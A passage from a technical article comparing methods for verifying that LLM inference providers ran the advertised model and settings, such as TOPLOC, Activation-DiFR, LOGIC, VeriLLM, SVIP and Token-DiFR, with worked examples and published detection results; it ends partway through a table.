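In ordinary arithmetic, the coefficients would be fractions with very long numerators and denominators. To avoid this, TOPLOC reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as a whole number. It then calculates modulo a prime that fits in 16 bits, keeping only the remainder from dividing by that prime after every step. Each coefficient is therefore a whole number that fits in two bytes, and the calculation involves no rounding.

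The positions also have to fit in 16 bits, and 131,071 is too large. So the provider looks for an injective modulus, a number m such that the 128 positions all leave different remainders when divided by m, and uses the remainders as the x-values. Such a number is easy to find. If the largest entries were at random positions in the list, a candidate near 65,500 would fail only about 6% of the time, and the provider could then try the next one.

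Suppose the provider has to record just three entries, with the value 9 at position 2, the value 4 at position 5 and the value 12 at position 11. Dividing by 3 won't do as a modulus, because all three positions leave remainder 2. Dividing by 4 gives the remainders 2, 1 and 3, so the points are (2, 9), (1, 4) and (3, 12). The polynomial through them is

f(x) = −x² + 8x − 3.

Modulo 17, −1 is the same as 16 and −3 is the same as 14, so the provider stores the coefficients 16, 8 and 14 together with the modulus 4. To check the entry at position 11, the verifier divides 11 by 4, takes the remainder 3 as x, and calculates 16 × 9 + 8 × 3 + 14 = 182. Dividing 182 by 17 leaves a remainder of 12, which is the stored value. With many coefficients, the verifier uses Horner's rule, which avoids calculating high powers of x. It multiplies the first coefficient by x, adds the next, multiplies the result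 by x, and continues until it has added the last coefficient.

A full proof takes up 258 bytes, with two bytes for each of its 128 coefficients and two for the modulus. Its size depends on how many entries the provider records, not on the length of the hidden state. A 2,000-token answer needs 63 proofs, which take up about 16 kilobytes, compared with 16 megabytes for the activations.

The library that Ong and colleagues released includes a small example that shows this layout. It builds proofs for a prompt of five tokens and an answer of ten, with hidden states of 16 numbers, keeping the four largest values from every three tokens of the answer. The library produces one proof for the prompt and four for the answer, the last of which covers a single token. Each proof is ten bytes long, with two for the modulus and eight for four coefficients. All five begin with the same two bytes, which encode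 the modulus 65,497. No proof covers more than 80 positions, so any large modulus gives each position a different remainder and the library doesn't need to try a second candidate.

### Checking the proof

The verifier replays the provider's answer in one prefill pass, divides the hidden states into the same groups of 32 tokens and finds the 128 largest entries in each group. For each of these entries, it evaluates the provider's polynomial at the position's remainder and compares the result with its own value.

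The library's page advertises checks up to 100 times faster than the original inference, while Karvonen and colleagues give a three- to fivefold advantage for prefill. The larger figure is plausible if the provider generated only a few answers at a time and left its GPU mostly idle. A busy provider batches many requests, so a verifier checking its work should expect an advantage closer to the smaller figure.

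The comparison works only for entries that the provider also recorded. In the toy case, suppose that noise on the verifier's GPU lowers the entry at position 5 slightly and raises the one at position 8, so that the verifier's three largest entries are at positions 2, 8 and 11. Position 8 leaves remainder 0, so the verifier evaluates f(0) and gets 14. The provider's value at position 8 may have been just under 4, but the proof doesn't contain it, and the polynomial takes arbitrary values away from the recorded points. If position 7 had entered the list instead, its remainder would have been 3, and the verifier would have received 12, the value for position 11.

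In a full proof, an arbitrary value is effectively a random 16-bit number. Eight of its bits form the exponent, so its exponent matches the verifier's about once in 256 times. Nearly every swap at the edge of the top 128 therefore causes one exponent mismatch, even if the two runs differ by less than a percent at the swapped positions.

Such swaps can easily outnumber the cases in which a recorded value crosses a power of two. As a rough model, suppose the 131,072 entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The 128 largest are then those above about 3.3 in absolute value, and there are about 450 entries per unit of size near this cut-off. If noise shifts every entry by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, about nine of the 128 fall below the cut-off and nine others replace them. Only one or two entries cross 4, the only power of two in the range. Real activations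 don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the numbers will differ. But Ong and colleagues also describe these swaps as a source of mismatches in honest runs, so the tolerance has to allow for them.

The verifier accepts a proof if it passes three tests, one for the number of exponent mismatches and two for the mantissas of the entries whose exponents agree. Ong and colleagues set separate limits for bf16 and fp32.

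| Largest accepted value | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent mismatches among the 128 entries | 38 | 8 |
| Mean mantissa difference | 10 | 256 |
| Median mantissa difference | 8 | 128 |

In bf16, at least 90 of the 128 exponents must match, and a mantissa difference of 10 is between 4% and 8% of the value. The fp32 mantissa limits are far stricter despite being larger numbers, because the fp32 mantissa has 16 more bits. One unit is therefore 65,536 times smaller, and a difference of 256 is at most 0.003% of the value.

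In the library's small example, the verifier's activations are all 1% larger than the provider's. All 20 exponents still agree, and the mean mantissa difference in each proof is between 1 and 2. This is about as expected, since 1% of a bf16 number is between 1.3 and 2.6 units of its mantissa. The library reports the number of matching exponents and the two mantissa statistics, and the user decides what to accept.

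### What the tests found

Ong and colleagues compared honest runs that used different GPUs and attention implementations. They then changed the provider's prompt or model while the verifier kept the reference configuration. The exponent mismatches for the honest runs and the altered runs fell into separate ranges.

| What differed from the verifier's run | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
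| Only the GPU or the attention kernel | at most 28 |
| The prompt | at least 67 |
| The model | at least 125 |

The result for a different model is close to what chance would give. If every looked-up value were random, an average of 0.5 of the 128 entries would have the right exponent, so there would usually be 127 or 128 mismatches. A proof from another model therefore contains almost no information about the expected model's largest activations, and TOPLOC easily rejects it.

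Altered prompts leave more exponents matching the verifier's, because the provider still runs the right model on the same answer. The lowest mismatch counts in these tests were 67, 74 and 95 out of 128 exponents, all well above the tolerance of 38.

The remaining test concerned a provider that claims to compute in fp32 but uses bf16. The mantissa limits detect this substitution. Rounding an fp32 number to bf16 moves it by up to 32,768 units of the fp32 mantissa and by about 16,000 on average. That average is about 64 times the accepted mean of 256. These figures cover only a single rounding at the end, and running the whole model in bf16 adds further errors. This substitution is much easier to catch than a switch from bf16 to a lower-precision format, because honest fp32 computation produces so little noise.

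### What "100% accuracy" covers

The abstract of the ICML paper says that TOPLOC detects changes to models, prompts or precision "with 100% accuracy", with no false positives or negatives in the experiments. This is correct, but the experiments covered only a few models and mostly large changes. Ong and colleagues also chose the thresholds from the same error tables that they used to report the accuracy. Honest runs had at most 28 mismatches and altered ones at least 67, so any tolerance from 28 to 66 would have given a perfect score. That score doesn't show how often the tolerance of 38 would fail on a new model or GPU, and 38 is only ten mismatches above the worst honest run.

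Ong and colleagues acknowledge that several changes may fall inside the tolerance. They warn that the margin is thin for fp8, the format a provider would be most likely to use to save money on a model advertised as bf16. They did not test compression of the KV cache or small edits to the prompt. Such edits should leave more than 61 exponents in agreement and could leave the 90 that the rule requires. Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights with a little extra training, raises the same doubt. A fine-tuned copy shares nearly all its weights with the original, whereas the substitutes in their tests were plainly different models. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival scheme, calls TOPLOC's prompt tests the easy case and notes that TOPLOC's proof covers only one layer.

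A customer could also make an honest provider fail the check by finding and deliberately sending prompts whose activations are unusually sensitive to noise, for instance because many entries lie close to the cut-off for the top 128. Ong and colleagues list this among the method's weaknesses, and it would matter most where a provider isn't paid if it fails the check. Prime Intellect itself uses a second version of TOPLOC to check work by outside contributors in a decentralized run.

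Karvonen and colleagues later tested TOPLOC on some of the changes that its developers had left unresolved. They report that a single threshold for all models misses minor deviations such as quantization, but the recorded activations do contain the information needed to detect them. Instead of using fixed thresholds, they averaged the TOPLOC scores over batches of tokens and trained a simple classifier to separate honest runs from each type of altered run. This method detected 4-bit quantization from relatively few tokens.

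It also detected an fp8 KV cache, but how much data this took depended heavily on the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, a score that is 0.5 for a test no better than guessing and 1 for a test that separates two groups perfectly, and considered only false positive rates below 1%. To reach an AUC of 0.999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model, TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes of fingerprint per token when provider and verifier both used H200 GPUs. When the provider used A100s instead, it needed 32 bytes per token. (The standard proof takes about 8, although Karvonen and colleagues took fingerprints of individual tokens and did not pool 32 of them. Random projections achieved the same detection with less data.)

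These results make the fixed thresholds look like the weakest part of TOPLOC. A verifier that knows the model and has both honest runs from the relevant hardware and examples of the cheating it wants to detect can learn much more from the same proofs. But it must recalibrate the test for every model, and it has no guarantee of catching kinds of cheating missing from its examples.

Whatever the threshold, a provider can generate text with a cheaper model and then pass it through the right model to build a valid proof, because the proof shows only that the tokens and the activations belong together. The verifier also needs the model's weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, to recompute the activations. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the customers of a company that keeps its weights secret have neither. TOPLOC would be useful to them only if the company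 gave an outside auditor access to both.

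## Comparing projections, log-probabilities and bit patterns

TOPLOC keeps the largest activations because rounding disturbs them least, but part of the proof is wasted whenever one activation replaces another in the top 128. A provider can instead combine all the activations into a few numbers, send the model's log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens, or send raw activations so that their bits can be compared. These records differ in size, the access they require and how small a change they reveal.

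### Random projections

Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, computed from every entry of a hidden state. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. It has k rows of D numbers each, where D is the number of entries in the hidden state and k is much smaller. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The provider multiplies its hidden state a by P and sends the k results, f = Pa. The verifier replays the answer, multiplies its own hidden state by P and calculates the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between the two fingerprints.

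Suppose hidden states have four entries and the matrix reduces them to two. Let its rows be (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½).

| Run | Hidden state | Fingerprint | Distance from verifier's hidden state | Distance from verifier's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | (3, −1, 2, 4) | (4, 1) | | |
| Honest provider | (3.02, −0.98, 1.98, 4.02) | (4.02, 0.98) | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| Quantized model | (3.3, −1.2, 2.1, 4.2) | (4.2, 1.2) | 0.424 | 0.283 |

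The projection shrinks both distances by about a third, so a tolerance of 0.1 would still separate the provider running the quantized model from the other one. Some changes don't affect the fingerprint at all. For example, adding 0.2 to the first entry and subtracting 0.2 from the third leaves it at (4, 1). Every projection to fewer dimensions misses some changes in this way, but with thousands of entries and a random matrix, a change caused by quantization is very unlikely to be one of them.

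On average, a random projection multiplies squared distances by k/D. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma limits how far individual distances stray from this average. For any n vectors and any error ε between 0 and 1, some projection keeps every squared distance within a factor of 1 ± ε of its expected value, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The length of the hidden state doesn't appear in this formula, so longer hidden states don't need longer fingerprints. For 1,000 vectors and an error of 50%, k has to be at least 332.

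Activation-DiFR uses between 1 and 64 numbers per token, which is too few for the lemma to guarantee the result, though it still explains the idea. With k numbers per token, the squared distance for a single token typically differs from its expected value by about √(2/k), or 50% when k is 8. Averaging over several tokens reduces this error. The verifier only needs to distinguish the small distances caused by rounding from the larger ones caused by a changed model, so approximate distances are enough.

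### How many tokens and bytes a projection needs

The following scores are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each cell gives the AUC over all false positive rates, followed by the AUC for rates below 1%.

| Tokens in the check | 4-bit weights | fp8 KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 / 0.666 | 0.921 / 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.9997 / 0.985 | 0.951 / 0.571 |
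| 4 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.984 / 0.700 |
| 8 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.929 |
| 16 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.998 |

Karvonen and colleagues say in the abstract of the ICML 2026 version that the method detects misconfigurations with as few as two tokens. This matches the first score for 4-bit weights. A verifier that can tolerate few false alarms should rely on the second score and use four tokens.

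The AUC over all false positive rates can also be misleading. A different random seed changes which tokens the provider picks but not how the model processes a given text, so a fingerprint of activations shouldn't reveal it. Yet at 16 tokens this AUC was 0.87 for a wrong seed. For false positive rates below 1%, it was 0.51, which is close to chance. The hardware probably explains the high score. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar effect with another measure and traced it to their test design. Their honest runs came from several set-ups and each altered run from only one, so a classifier could learn to recognise the set-up.

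To compare how many bytes per token Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC need, they varied the number of values per token and how many tokens in each group of 32 carried a fingerprint. They then looked for the combination that used the fewest bytes while detecting an fp8 KV cache with a false positive rate below 1%. The verifier always used an H200. Each cell gives the bytes per token for Activation-DiFR, then for TOPLOC.

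| AUC to reach | Llama 3.1 8B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on H200 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 / 0.219 | 0.156 / 0.312 | 1.438 / 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 / 0.406 | 0.219 / 0.438 | 2 / 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 / 0.625 | 0.281 / 0.562 | 7.25 / 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 0.375 / 0.75 | 30 / 54 |

Activation-DiFR needed 43–86% less data than TOPLOC across all comparisons. This is probably because each projected number carries information from the whole hidden state, and a near-tie in size can't cause an entry to drop out of the record. The saving is largest when the provider and verifier use different GPUs.

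These sizes assume one byte per recorded value, so 0.375 bytes per token means 12 values for every 32 tokens, such as four values at each of three tokens. A bf16 number takes two bytes, so the real sizes would be double unless the provider rounded the values further. TOPLOC also stores each value in two bytes, so its sizes would double too and the comparison would stay about the same.

### Log-probabilities from a standard API

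TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both require the provider to add code to its inference engine, because engines don't normally return hidden states. Most engines can return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the most likely next tokens. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) uses these as the fingerprint. The method comes from Inference.net, a company whose network lets any GPU owner serve models. The network has included up to 10,000 GPUs, from laptops to data centres, so a method that works with unmodified engines is appealing.

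The provider sends the 20 most likely candidates for each token of the answer, along with their log-probabilities. It rounds each log-probability to the nearest 0.001, sorts the values, stores the differences between neighbours and compresses the result. This takes 25–31 bytes per token, or roughly 250–313 kilobytes for 10,000 tokens.

The verifier picks positions in the answer at random, ten by default, and recomputes the log-probabilities there. At each position it keeps only the candidates that appear on both lists. It then pools the provider's values from all positions into one sample and its own values into another, and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(x) is the share of the provider's values that are no larger than x, and G(x) is the same share for the verifier's values, the test finds the largest gap between them:

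Δ = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

The test converts Δ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large between two independent samples from the same distribution. LOGIC accepts the provider if the p-value is at least 0.95.

Inference.net tested this on Llama 3.2 3B with 10,000 prompts, using ten candidates at each of 40 positions.

| Provider's run | p-value |
|---|---|
| Correct model in bf16, on an H100 or RTX 4090 | above 0.999 |
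| Same model quantized to fp8 | about 0.150 |
| Llama 3.2 1B instead | about 0.006 |

Singh reports 100% separation between honest and dishonest providers. These are the company's own results for one small model, and they don't include a false positive rate for a larger set of GPUs and engines. The figure of 25–31 bytes is for 20 candidates per token, but the detection tests used ten.

The p-value threshold of 0.95 is in effect a tolerance on Δ, not a 5% error rate. If the two samples were independent draws from the same distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and LOGIC would reject 95% of honest providers. Honest providers pass because the two samples contain almost the same numbers, which makes Δ nearly zero. If all ten candidates match at each of the 40 positions, each sample has 400 values, and a p-value of 0.95 corresponds to a Δ of about 3.7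 percentage points. The fp8 p-value of 0.150 corresponds to about 8 points.

This tolerance depends on the amount of data. With ten positions instead of 40, a gap of 8 points would give a p-value of about 0.9, just below the threshold. A test with the default number of positions may therefore separate fp8 from bf16 much less clearly than the published test did.

Pooling also discards information about which value belongs to which token. Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a log-probability of −0.1 and "no" one of −2.4, and the provider reports the two values reversed. The pooled samples are identical, so Δ is zero, although the two models disagree about the answer. Singh also tracks the correlation between matching pairs of values, which would reveal the swap. Comparing each pair directly, as Activation-DiFR does with its token-by-token distance, would avoid the problem.

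TOPLOC checks activations from both the prefill and decode phases. In their tests, Ong and colleagues generated 512 tokens for each prompt and recorded one set of activations for the prompt and 16 during decode. Singh's main argument for LOGIC concerns providers that process the prompt with the right model and then generate the answer with a cheaper one. Singh wrongly says that TOPLOC misses this because it checks only prefill.

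LOGIC catches a provider that sends the cheaper model's own log-probabilities. But the provider can instead run the finished answer through the right model and send those log-probabilities. The same method works against fingerprints of activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the saving, since the provider still has to run the right model. However, prefill is so much faster than decode that the extra pass could cost the provider much less than generating the answer with the right model.

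### Comparing exponents and mantissas

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the hidden states themselves. The system divides a model's layers among computers owned by different people. Each computer already has to send its full hidden states to the next, so the verifiers can receive copies. For Qwen2.5-7B, each hidden state has 3,584 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes in fp32.

Each provider also publishes a Merkle-tree hash of its hidden states on a blockchain. The hash only prevents the provider from changing its numbers after it learns which entries the system will check. Nobody compares it with a hash from the verifier, so benign noise doesn't matter. Each verifier compares the provider's complete hidden states with its own, while a program on the blockchain compares only a random sample of entries from the last token.

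To compare two runs, VeriLLM splits every number into its sign, exponent and mantissa. It counts how often the exponents differ and sorts the mantissa differences into large and small, separately for matching and differing exponents. It also calculates the mean difference between the values, which shows whether one run's values are systematically higher.

In an honest run, a differing exponent should usually come with a large mantissa difference. When noise moves a value up across a power of two, for example from 3.99 to 4.01, its mantissa falls from near the maximum to near zero. In a quantized model, exponents can differ because the values are far apart, and the mantissas then follow no such pattern.

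Wang and colleagues tested this on two very different machines, an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090. In the honest comparison, both ran the same version of Qwen2.5-7B. In the second, the RTX 5090 ran a 4-bit AWQ-quantized version, while the M4 recomputed the hidden states with the original model. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for 1,024 entries.

| Statistic | Accepted range | Honest run | Quantized model |
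|---|---|---|---|
| Exponents that differ | below 5% | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Small mantissa differences, where exponents match | above 80% | 80.8% | 23.5% |
| Large mantissa differences, where exponents differ | above 75% | 76.7% | 58.2% |
| Mean difference | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.003 | −0.019 |

The quantized model fails all four tests, and the second test separates it most widely from the honest run. The honest run passes two of the tests only narrowly. With a sample of 64 entries it would have failed both, with 79% where the rule requires 80% and 67% where it requires 75%. The 67% would also fail under the blockchain program's looser limits, but it is based on only three differing exponents, so it is very sensitive to chance. The honest counts for all 3,584 entries are hard to reconcile with the rest, because they include only one differing exponent, compared with 30 among 1,024 entries.

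In a larger analysis, Wang and colleagues report that these limits detect 99.85% of attacks and reject 1.9% of honest runs. The attacks include verifiers who submit results without doing the computation, which should be easier to detect than a quantized model. The honest runs across different machines used fp32, and bf16 would produce much more noise.

Measurements by Ong and colleagues suggest that the 5% limit on exponents may be too strict for bf16. They compared hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B from decode and prefill at the 2,048th token of an answer. Exponents differed in 8.5% of all 4,096 entries, but in only 0.5% of the 128 largest. The model and software differ from those in VeriLLM, so the figures don't apply to it directly. But they show that sampling entries at random produces more mismatches than choosing the largest, because it includes most of the small values that TOPLOC leaves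 out.

### A trained test of the prompt

All of these methods require the verifier to run the model again. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to spare the customer that work in *SVIP*, an earlier proposal. They first tested whether the text alone reveals which model wrote it, by training a classifier to distinguish Llama 2 13B's answers from those of six smaller models. The classifier rejected 36.1% of Llama 2 13B's answers and accepted 58.9% of the smaller models' answers.

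SVIP therefore requires the provider to return information from the hidden states. A company that connects customers with providers trains two small networks for each large model. The provider runs the first network on the last hidden states of the prompt and returns a vector of 1,024 numbers, about 4 kilobytes. The customer feeds this vector into the second network, which predicts which words occur in the prompt. If the vocabulary were only a, b, c and d, the correct prediction for the prompt "abcc" would be (1, 1, 1, 0). The company trains both networks only on hidden states from the right model, so the prediction should fail when the provider uses a different model.

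A simpler classifier could learn to recognise hidden states from the right model, but a provider could defeat it by sending old hidden states from an unrelated prompt. SVIP prevents this by requiring the vector to match the customer's prompt.

The vector still doesn't have to come from a language model. A provider that knows the second network and how to calculate the correct result can search for a vector that produces it. When Sun and colleagues tried this attack on the basic version of their method, it succeeded 99.90% of the time. The full version gives each customer a secret that changes the expected result, but the company has to periodically replace the secrets and retrain the networks. Sun and colleagues estimate that the networks can handle 80 to 120 million prompts before they need retraining. Ong and colleagues object that a trusted company has to do the retraining, and that a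 provider could learn a secret by signing up as a customer.

On five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly rejected 3.49% of honest results on average and accepted fewer than 3% of results from six smaller models. Sun and colleagues call the first figure the false negative rate, but most papers on inference verification call it the false positive rate. A customer can reduce both error rates by combining many prompts. According to Sun and colleagues, 30 prompts bring both below one in 100,000 if each is under 5% for a single prompt. This assumes that errors are independent, which they would not be if the networks regularly made errors on one kind of prompt.

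The substitutes in these tests were smaller models, so the results don't show whether SVIP can detect quantization. In the basic version, the vector depends only on the prompt, so the provider could process the prompt with the right model and write the answer with another. Singh wrongly thought TOPLOC would miss this fraud.

### Choosing between the fingerprints

The table compares these methods with TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC side by side, but the other results come from tests on different models and kinds of cheating.

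| Method | Data sent | Access needed | Tokens in a check | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | hidden states from the provider's engine; model weights | 32 | fp8 KV cache, with a trained classifier |
| Activation-DiFR | 0.4–30 bytes per token for an fp8 KV cache | hidden states from the provider's engine; model weights | 4 for 4-bit weights, about 16 for an fp8 KV cache | fp8 KV cache |
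| LOGIC | 25–31 bytes per token | log-probabilities from a standard API; model weights | 40 | model quantized to fp8 |
| VeriLLM | about 14,000 bytes per token | full hidden states; weights of the layers to check | 1 for the check on the blockchain | 8-bit weights and activations |
| SVIP | about 4,000 bytes per prompt | small trained networks and a secret; the customer needs no weights | one prompt | a smaller model |

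For a million tokens, TOPLOC's records take up about 8 megabytes, LOGIC's about 30 megabytes, and VeriLLM's hidden states 14 gigabytes. Few providers would care about the difference between 8 and 30 megabytes, so access and sensitivity matter more than size when choosing among the compact methods.

Activation-DiFR has the strongest evidence that it can detect small changes, and it is the natural choice if the provider agrees to modify its engine. LOGIC suits a verifier that can get only log-probabilities, but comparing them in matching pairs would make better use of them than the published test does.

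## Checking the chosen tokens with a shared random seed

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR show only that the activations match the text, so a provider can generate the text with a cheaper model and then compute the fingerprint with the correct one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore distinguish between evidence that the activations can be reconstructed and evidence that the model generated the answer.

Fingerprints leave out the sampling step, which turns logits into a token. Sampling takes little computation, but a mistake there can ruin an answer. The Anthropic bug that put Thai characters into English replies was a sampling error, and a verifier comparing activations might have found nothing wrong with those replies.

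Karvonen and colleagues designed a second method, Token-DiFR, to check sampling as well. The verifier works out which token the reference configuration would have chosen at each position and measures how far the provider's token was from being chosen. The provider doesn't send a fingerprint, because the verifier checks the answer's tokens directly.

### Gumbel-Max sampling

At temperatures above 0, the choice of token is random, so the verifier needs the same random numbers as the provider to repeat it. These come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. A provider and a verifier with the same generator and seed therefore get identical random numbers.

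vLLM and most other modern engines use these numbers in a procedure called Gumbel-Max sampling. The engine first removes unlikely tokens. Top-k filtering keeps the k tokens with the highest logits, and top-p filtering keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For each remaining token i, the engine turns a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 into noise with a Gumbel distribution:

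gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ).

A u of 0.5 gives noise of 0.37, while 0.01 gives −1.53 and 0.99 gives 4.60. The engine then adds the noise to the logits ℓᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the largest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓᵢ + T gᵢ.

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. To see why, let Eᵢ = −ln uᵢ, which follows an exponential distribution. The token with the largest ℓᵢ + T gᵢ also has the smallest Eᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵢ is its probability at temperature T. Eᵢ/pᵢ is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate pᵢ. Among several independent events of this kind, each happens first with probability proportional to its rate. The probabilities pᵢ sum to 1, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ.

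When the seed is fixed, the noise is a list of known numbers, so the provider and verifier can choose different tokens only if their logits differ.

### Scoring the provider's token

The Token-DiFR score for a claimed token c is the gap between the largest total and the total for c, both computed from the verifier's own logits:

δ = max (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c).

The score is 0 when the verifier would have chosen the same token. The following example has three candidate tokens and a temperature of 1.

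| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Total | Score if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 68% | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
| B | 4.20 | 31% | 0.88 | 5.08 | 0.02 |
| C | 1.00 | 1% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.60 |

The verifier would have chosen A. If the provider claims B, its logits need to differ from the verifier's by only 0.02 to explain the choice. Rounding can easily cause a difference that small, because the median shift that Cooper and colleagues measured between GPUs was 0.063. If the provider claims C, the logits would have to differ by 3.60, nearly 60 times that median, so rounding is not a plausible explanation.

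Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the right model picks C about once in 80 tries, which is too often to reject a single answer for containing it. The seed can also expose a wrong token that looks plausible. If the noise for B had been −0.30, its total would have been 3.90, or 1.20 below the highest total, although its probability would still have been 31%.

The temperature multiplies the noise, not the logits, so the score is always in the same units and verifiers can compare scores from requests at different temperatures.

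If the verifier's top-k or top-p filter removes the claimed token, the score is infinite. This occasionally happens to honest providers, because rounding can move a token across the filter's cutoff. It affected about 0.05% of tokens in honest runs of the two smaller models in the experiment below. A single infinite score would make the average infinite, so Karvonen and colleagues cap the scores. A cap that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds usually worked well for detecting quantization, while a higher cap was better for detecting rare bugs.

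### How much the tokens reveal

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The reference configuration ran each model in vLLM with bf16 precision, a temperature of 1, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 50. Four other honest configurations changed the type or number of GPUs or used the Hugging Face library. Four more configurations each had one fault: 4-bit weights, an fp8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or a wrong seed.

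Karvonen and colleagues ran 2,000 prompts through each of the nine configurations, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. Many answers ended sooner, and the counts in their tables range from about 380,000 to 810,000 tokens per configuration. They describe each configuration as producing about a million tokens, which is the most the set-up could produce.

The following table gives the share of tokens that matched the verifier's choice when the provider used an H200. The last column shows how large the score gets for the worst 1% of tokens from Llama 3.1 8B.

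| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Score at the 99th percentile (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference configuration | 99% | 99% | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0.09 |
| fp8 KV cache | 97% | 97% | 96% | 0.24 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% | 1.04 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% | 5.58 |

The paper reports a match rate of over 98% for honest runs. This holds for both smaller models in every honest configuration, but Qwen3-30B-A3B matched only 97% of the time when the provider used a single A100, and 95% with the Hugging Face library.

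Even a wrong seed left at least three-quarters of the tokens unchanged. At most positions, the leading token is so far ahead that noise is unlikely to change the choice, so these tokens provide almost no evidence about the seed or small errors in the logits. The evidence comes from the few positions where the choice is close, and the size of the gap there also matters. For Llama, the higher temperature and the fp8 cache gave the same match rate, but the cache produced larger gaps. A test that only counts matches would not detect this difference.

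The match rates give a rough estimate of how many tokens a verifier needs. In 300 tokens from Llama, an honest run would produce about three mismatches and a 4-bit model about 24, so the two are easy to tell apart. An fp8 cache would produce about nine, which an honest run could also produce by chance. In 3,000 tokens, the expected counts are 30 for an honest run and 90 for an fp8 cache, and an honest run would very rarely reach 90 by chance.

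These estimates fit the results. For the two smaller models, the verifier needed 100–500 tokens to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, and usually 1,000–5,000 to detect an fp8 cache. When the provider of Qwen3-30B-A3B used the same GPU type and software as the verifier, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest faults, including the temperature of 1.1. (Some of those faults become undetectable when the verifier has to accept several types of hardware.)

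Karvonen and colleagues say in the abstract that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that AUC is calculated over all false positive rates. When only rates below 1% are counted, the AUC was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000 tokens. The honest runs for these scores apparently used several hardware set-ups, so a verifier with matching hardware may need fewer tokens.

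Token-DiFR also detected faults in sampling alone. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that picked 1% of tokens at random from the top 2 or top 32 candidates, regardless of their probabilities. The method detected both versions of the bug in Llama from modest numbers of tokens. With 32 candidates, nearly every random pick from Llama fell outside the verifier's filters, which raised the share of infinite scores from 0.04% to 0.9%. A check of activations would have missed the bug because the model itself ran correctly.

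### A verdict on many answers

For general use, Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000–10,000 tokens, or at least ten answers of the length they tested. The result applies to the batch as a whole. If a provider uses an fp8 cache for one answer in ten, the average score rises only a tenth as much as if it used the cache for all of them. Because the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, detecting this smaller rise takes roughly 100 times as many tokens.

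A verifier can also score each answer separately. A 500-token answer may be long enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but usually not an fp8 cache. The published token counts may be too low for single answers, because Karvonen and colleagues built their batches from tokens drawn at random across all answers. A single answer could be mostly predictable text, such as a list of numbers or standard code, with few close choices.

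### Cross-entropy

If the provider won't share a seed, the verifier can still check how probable the answer is under the reference configuration. The usual measure is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a token with probability p. In the example above, A scores 0.38, B scores 1.18 and C scores 4.38, regardless of the noise. A quantized model chooses tokens that are slightly less likely under the original model, so its average cross-entropy is higher.

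Cross-entropy needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization, because it varies a lot even when the provider is honest. With an honest provider, Llama's cross-entropy averages 0.50 per token with a standard deviation of 0.92, and 4-bit weights raise the average to 0.56. Over n tokens, the average typically varies by 0.92/√n, so the rise of 0.06 stands out only when n is well above (0.92/0.06)², or about 235. The Token-DiFR score rises by 0.04 and has a standard deviation of 0.21 in the 4-bit run, so the same calculation gives (0.21/0.04)², or about 28.

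The average also depends on the content of the text. Text that counts upwards from 1 has a much lower cross-entropy than a list of random numbers, even if the right model wrote both. A verifier therefore has to compare answers given to the same kinds of prompt.

### Hiding quantization by retuning the temperature

A provider can lower its average cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues used this to hide quantization by searching for a temperature at which the quantized model's average matched the reference. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The averages leave out tokens that the verifier's filters remove.

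| Provider's run | Temperature | Average cross-entropy | Average Token-DiFR score | Matching tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference configuration | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 99% |
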